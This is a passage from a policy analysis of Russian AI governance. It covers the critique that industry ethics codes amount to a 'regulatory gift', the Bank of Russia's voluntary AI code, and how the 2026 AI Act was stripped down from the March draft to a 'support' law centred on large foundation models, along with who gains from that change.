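The most serious academic criticism concerns why Russia chose soft rules. Papyshev and Yarime (2022), in *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*, drew on 50 interviews with Russian policymakers, representatives of AI companies and academics. They concluded that large Russian technology companies strongly influenced the new regime. According to the paper, the companies saw a chance to avoid oversight by "washing out concrete regulatory measures from the policy". This left mainly a set of unenforceable ethical principles that the industry would apply to itself.

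Papyshev and Yarime call this a *regulatory gift*. A government makes such a gift deliberately, because it believes the public will gain, whereas in regulatory capture an industry bends a regulator to its own interests at the public's expense. The Russian government thought that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the country, and it was already lifting barriers for domestic IT companies to help them withstand sanctions. Any harm is unintended, but companies get an opportunity for *ethics washing*, or using ethical promises to look responsible without changing what they do.

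Other evidence fits this account. The 2020 Concept had already called for codes of ethics and for business to help prepare legal acts, so the state was willing to give companies a say in the rules. The Alliance's brochure tells companies that joining the Code lets them "communicate their position to the state through self-regulation tools". This shows that the Alliance promoted the Code as a channel for lobbying as well as a guide to conduct, though there is nothing improper about a business association offering its members a hearing. Business also continued to help with drafting. According to Neznamov and colleagues, when the Concept expired at the end of 2024, an industry association whose description matches the Alliance prepared an updated draft to run until 2030 and discussed it with the Federation Council and the Ministry of Digital Development.

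The study's fifty interviews, all in one country, are good evidence of how people in a small policy circle understood what happened, but weaker evidence of motive, particularly when one group describes another's. They also cannot show how Russian companies would have behaved under a stricter law. The study identifies an opportunity for ethics washing but does not count how many companies took it. It was published in December 2022, when the Commission was only months old and most of today's signatories had not yet joined, so it explains how the regime began better than how it has worked since.

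The Alliance does not seem to have answered Papyshev and Yarime directly. Its brochure suggests a reply by saying that soft law "balances" state regulation, which implies that the two belong together. That would be a good answer if the Alliance had proposed specific binding duties to go with the Code, but the Code proposes none apart from the line on strong AI. The Alliance's part in drafting the 2026 AI Act is a later and better test of whether it supports such duties.

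### The central bank's code for finance

The Bank of Russia, a regulator with real powers, has also favoured soft rules. In July 2025 it sent financial institutions an advisory code on AI with five principles: human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. According to the Bank's *Five principles for using AI* (2025), it chose soft regulation after studying global trends in AI regulation and discussing what market participants were already doing. This explains how the Bank reached its decision more than why, and does not mention any harm that binding rules would have caused.

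The Bank's code is more practical than the Alliance's. It recommends that clients be able to speak to an employee instead of an AI system and have an employee review decisions made with AI. Lenders should ignore a client's race, nationality, language, religion and party membership. Institutions should keep a central record of their AI models, assign each a risk level, put employees in control of high-risk decisions and log incidents. They should also ensure that outside contractors follow the code, which could extend it to technology companies that the Bank does not supervise.

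Some recommendations have generous exceptions. For example, a bank should tell clients how to get a favourable decision from an AI system, but it may withhold this if it has reasonable grounds to think that explaining would make the system less effective. A lender worried about applicants gaming its credit model could use that exception often.

The Bank has since planned follow-up that the Alliance's Code lacks. In November 2025, the Bank of Russia (2025) proposed to monitor compliance with its own code, develop methods for applying particular provisions and collect examples of good practice. At the time, one in five financial organisations was using AI and another third planned to start within three years. By mid-2026 the Bank had added recommendations on information security for AI in finance, which build on its code and cover threat models and protective measures. The recommendations are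 not binding, but they give institutions something specific to check.

The Bank's choice is reasonable evidence that a regulator can sensibly begin with soft rules, but much weaker evidence for leaving oversight to the industry. Banks know that this advice comes from their supervisor, which may later make it compulsory, so their compliance would not show that companies would follow a code with no regulator behind it.

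## From draft AI laws to the 2026 act

The Code of Ethics covers only what legislation does not, so a general AI law would reduce the role of the Alliance's rules. The idea of such a law is older than the Alliance. Neznamov and colleagues recall that in 2016 Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of Mail.ru, proposed a draft law on robots, mainly to start a public discussion. More serious drafts followed in 2025 and 2026. The last became the 2026 AI Act, after the government removed most of the duties that an earlier version would have placed on companies.

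### The drafts of 2025

Public discussion of a draft law "On Regulating AI Systems in Russia" began in February 2025. Neznamov and colleagues describe it as a comprehensive framework for developing and using AI, and mention that a working group on it met at the State Duma. They do not connect the Alliance with the draft law.

The paper credits an "Association for Artificial Intelligence" with a draft that would replace the 2020 Concept and run until 2030. This is almost certainly the Alliance, because the mission given for the association matches the Alliance's own, but the paper never uses the Alliance's usual name.

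The association based its draft on proposals from industry organisations and kept the hybrid approach. It is unclear whether the government ever approved the draft. If the association was the Alliance, its own proposal for the years to 2030 was another policy plan, not a statute.

In 2025 Senator Vladimir Kozhin organised a working group in the upper house to draft firmer limits on risky uses of generative AI. One member, Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the InfoWatch group and board chair of an association of Russian software developers, described the group's bill in ComNews's *Глава АРПП раскритиковала законопроект Минцифры об ИИ* (2026). The bill restricted the use of AI in areas such as education, public administration and law-making, but not its development. It also introduced the idea of "trusted" AI, which two security agencies, FSTEC and the FSB, would check together with a research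 consortium. President Putin saw the bill on 9 December 2025 and supported the initiative, but Kasperskaya says the Ministry of Digital Development then heavily reworked the bill.

### The March 2026 draft

The ministry's draft of 18 March 2026 covered the whole life of an AI system and gave each participant separate duties. For instance, the company that trained a model would be the *developer*, and a shop that connected the model to its own website would be an *operator*. According to the law firm KKMP, the shop would also be a *service owner* once outside customers could use the system.

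BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, sets out what each would have to do:

- Developers had to remove features that could lead to discrimination, document how the model works and assess its likely risks.
- Operators had to test whether people could use the system unlawfully, keep a record of incidents and suspend the system immediately if it threatened life, health, property or state security.
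- Service owners had to tell users that they were dealing with AI and limit the generation of illegal content.

Each of the three would be liable for harm from defects it could have found with reasonable care. An operator that paid compensation could recover the money from a developer at fault. Government agencies could order unscheduled inspections of operators and issue binding instructions.

The draft also let people affected by an automated decision demand an explanation and a review involving a human. In cases chosen by the government, companies would have to offer a way to get the service without AI, which BGP Litigation expected to be expensive for those that had already cut their customer-service staff. But BGP Litigation found the protection against automated decisions weaker than in the existing Law on Personal Data, which generally forbids basing decisions with legal consequences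 only on automated processing unless the person has consented in writing.

Of the three labels for models, *trusted* was a security label, while *sovereign* and *national* were labels of origin that brought state support. State information systems, and important critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies and state corporations, could use only models from a register of trusted ones. To enter the register, a model had to meet FSTEC and FSB security requirements, process data only in Russia and satisfy the quality rules of the relevant industry. In March the criteria for sovereign and national models were identical: Russian citizens and companies had to carry out every stage of development in Russia, including assembling the training data.

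The draft also contained benefits for companies. Data centres on a government list could get cheaper electricity, tax relief and public funding. The main duties would not have begun until September 2027.

It is hard to tell which of these duties the Alliance opposed. Its later statement about its role does not mention any clause, and complaints from other businesses do not show what the Alliance wanted.

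### What the government took out

By 22 June the government had cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and changed its title from "regulation" to "support", according to Капранов (2026), in *Правительство представило новую версию закона об ИИ*. The new version dropped the duties of operators, service owners and users. It dealt only with *large foundation models*, which have at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can perform many different tasks. One commentator quoted in the article said the law no longer regulated how AI is applied to people.

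The State Duma passed the bill at second reading without amendments, according to BFM.ru's *Клименко* (2026), so the June changes largely settled the act's content.

| | March draft | June text and 2026 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Russian citizens and companies had to assemble the data for sovereign and national models in Russia | No duty to train only on Russian data |
| Cross-border AI | A ban, which raised fears that Russia would block foreign models | No general ban, but the government may reserve some uses for sovereign or national models |
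| Labelling | Compulsory for AI-generated audio and video | The user decides |
| Trusted models | A register, with a monopoly on some state uses | No such category |

Not all the changes helped every developer. According to BGP Litigation, the March draft allowed computer analysis of copyrighted works without limiting this to a particular class of model. The act allows training on such works without the owner's permission only for sovereign and national models. A small Russian company whose model has neither status therefore lost an exemption that the March draft had offered.

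The government also distinguished between the two labels of origin. A sovereign model must be entirely the work of its Russian developer, who must be able to reproduce the whole process. A national model may include foreign components under an open licence. Denuo cites the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models that Russian businesses already build on.

Some security checks remain without the trusted category. Government officials told Капранов that FSTEC and the FSB already set requirements for software in critical infrastructure, and that models that fail them cannot be used there. This is a reasonable argument against a second register, but it does not cover the industry-specific quality requirements that disappeared with the register.

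### Labelling as an example

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI service to make a video of a well-known doctor recommending a useless medicine, then posts it on a social network.

Under the March draft, the owner of the AI service would have had to put a warning in the video that both people and machines could recognise, and removing it would have been an offence. A social network with at least 100,000 daily users would also have had to check for synthetic material itself, and either delete unlabelled videos or warn viewers about them. Two companies would therefore have had a legal duty to stop the fraudster. However, the parties could agree by contract to leave the warning out, and BGP Litigation pointed out that automatic detection would take a lot of time and money.

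The act only requires an AI service to let users add a warning, so a fraudster will leave it out. The user and the service agree on the warning's form and content. A social network must offer a similar option only if it has more than 500,000 daily users in Russia, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

Voluntary labels may still help advertisers and artists who want to be open about using AI. They do little against deception, because the people with the most to hide are the least likely to add them. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, said the new legal framework was needed partly to protect citizens from deepfakes. But according to *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* (Куликов and Капранов, 2026), he also said the government was still working on measures against deepfake fraud. Protection against that fraud will therefore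 have to come from other rules.

### The act and its timetable

The State Duma adopted the bill on 8 July 2026, the date given in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) and in summaries from two other law firms. Some accounts give 9 July, which comes from news reports published the day after the vote. The president signed the bill on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ.

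The act has been in force since 1 September, but many of its practical provisions have not yet taken effect. Those that took effect in September are general provisions, including the legal definitions of AI and of large models. The labelling rules, the copyright exemption and the duties of sovereign and national developers take effect on 1 March 2027. These developers will have to secure their models, set rules for operating them and keep technical documentation. From the same day, the government will be able to reserve uses for Russian models. Models already in use in a reserved area by then can stay until 1 September 2032, provided their data remain in Russia.

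The billion-parameter threshold leaves many familiar risks outside the act. Denuo notes that it excludes narrow models, such as those behind recommendation systems. A typical credit-scoring model would also be far too small. Roman Mezentsev, an independent expert on banking technology, told Куликов and Капранов that bank clients should have a right to demand human review of an AI credit score. The March draft included a general right of this kind, but the act does not, so clients have to rely on the Law on Personal Data and the central bank's voluntary code.

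By-laws will decide much of what the act means in practice. The government still has to determine:

- how a model obtains sovereign or national status;
- who checks that it complies with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values", and how;
- which uses are closed to other models;
- what support developers receive;
- how they get access to data in state information systems.

The act also says violators will be liable, but specific penalties do not yet exist. A draft government resolution would make the Ministry of Digital Development the main regulator.

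Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma's information policy committee, said lawmakers had deliberately avoided excessive rules and industry detail so that regulation could adapt to new technology. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first by-laws in autumn 2026. According to Миронов, Grigorenko said in late September that officials were still preparing them and that no second package of measures was planned for the time being. But in July, *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), by lawyers at Firm.One, had listed the stricter March draft among the federal laws still being worked on.

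### How much did the Alliance change?

On 21 July 2026, between the Duma's vote and the president's signature, AI Alliance Russia stated that it had "played a key role in drafting the bill" by presenting a consolidated position on behalf of business. In the same statement, Vedyakhin used the slightly weaker word "important" and explained that the heads of member companies sit on a presidential AI task force and lead key working groups. He was speaking to a Chinese financial publication during an AI conference, where the Alliance had good reason to advertise its influence.

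Some of this has support from the government. Grigorenko said that officials had revised the bill with business proposals in mind, but he did not name the Alliance (Самусенко, 2026, *Правкомиссия одобрила законопроект о поддержке искусственного интеллекта*). The revised bill also resembles what Alliance officers had long asked for, since it removes obstacles, supports Russian developers and adds few duties.

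But others also wanted several of these changes. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, a body of legal experts, objected that parts of the original bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Denuo attributes the removal of the liability rules, the cross-border ban and the trusted category to that criticism. This is convincing for liability, which the Civil Code covers, and for the rules on who owns AI-generated works, but less convincing for the ban on cross-border AI, which has little to do with civil law.

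The move to voluntary labelling is probably the change most likely to have come from business influence. It saves large platforms a lot of work, and the legal experts' objections, as Denuo reports them, do not explain it. But any social network would have wanted this change, whether or not it belonged to the Alliance.

The Alliance therefore probably took part, and business as a whole probably got much of what it wanted. To show that its role was "key", the Alliance would need to publish its dated proposals so that others could compare them with the March and June texts. A government that openly rewrites a bill around business proposals to help national developers also comes close to what Papyshev and Yarime call regulatory gifting.

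### Who gains?

Kasperskaya argues that the bill promotes only Yandex's and Sber's AI systems. She says "sovereign" is essentially a geographical label and cannot guarantee that a model is safe. She also objects that the law lets people use AI in place of textbooks or to write legislation. According to BFM.ru's *Касперская раскритиковала доработанный законопроект об ИИ* (2026), critics also said that the text failed to protect citizens' rights, though some in the market preferred it to the previous version.

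Kasperskaya helped write the rival bill, so she is hardly neutral, and she exaggerated at least one point. She said the law went from introduction to adoption in a week, which she called unprecedented, according to BFM.ru's *Наталья Касперская высказалась о «спешно принятом» законе об ИИ* (2026). The process took 13 days, which was still very quick for the country's first AI law. Her complaint about citizens' rights is well founded, because the government removed specific rights that were in the March draft. The act is also very different from the law Khinshtein called for in 2024, which would have kept AI under human control.

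German Klimenko, who chairs the council of a fund for developing the digital economy, denied that the law was about a monopoly for Yandex and Sber. In his view, the large companies would get only critical infrastructure, while everyone else had got what they wanted. But critical infrastructure is a broad category in Russian law, covering banking, healthcare, energy, transport and communications. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list could be broader than the state systems mentioned in the bill's explanatory note, which would force more organisations to give up foreign models.

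Grigorenko's main reply is that the law introduces no bans. This is true of the act as it stands, but the act lets the government exclude foreign models from particular uses, which would have the same effect as a ban for a company in one of those fields.

Artem Karpov, operations director of ArchiTech AI, was more moderate than Kasperskaya. He told ComNews that he would not say the law served particular companies, but that rules built around national foundation models would inevitably strengthen those that already have the infrastructure, computing power and data. This seems right, though the June changes are not the only reason, since BGP Litigation had already predicted that the March draft would concentrate the market around a few large players. The later text may even make entry cheaper for smaller developers because it allows open foreign components in national models, but much depends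 on how costly it will be to obtain the status.

Competition law sets some limits on the winners. Firm.One's lawyers think the antitrust authority could find that makers of large models dominate their market, especially if the state supports them and reserves customers for them. A dominant company is not allowed to unreasonably refuse access to its data or set discriminatory terms. These rules apply after a company has become dominant, so they may curb abuse without preventing the concentration that worries Karpov.

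Authors and publishers have a more direct grievance. From March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models can train on a work without permission if they have a lawful copy or if the work is publicly available without technical barriers. The act has no provision on payment, and Denuo assumes that such use will be free. Writers whose stories are on an open website lack the protection that a newspaper can get from a paywall. The lawyer Alexander Zhuravlev told Kommersant in May that training AI on authors' texts could hardly be called quotation, which Russian law allows without permission in certain cases. Under the act's separate exemption, these developers do not need to rely on the quotation rule. They can argue that asking millions of authors for permission would be impractical, but this does not explain why only companies with a particular status should get the material free.

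The act may also give these companies more say over voluntary rules. According to Firm.One, the act's support measures for developers of sovereign and national models include the opportunity to help write ethical rules for AI and propose changes to government policy. The Alliance has done both since its early years without a statute. Once the new statuses exist, the by-laws on who receives them will also help determine which companies have a legal basis for this work.
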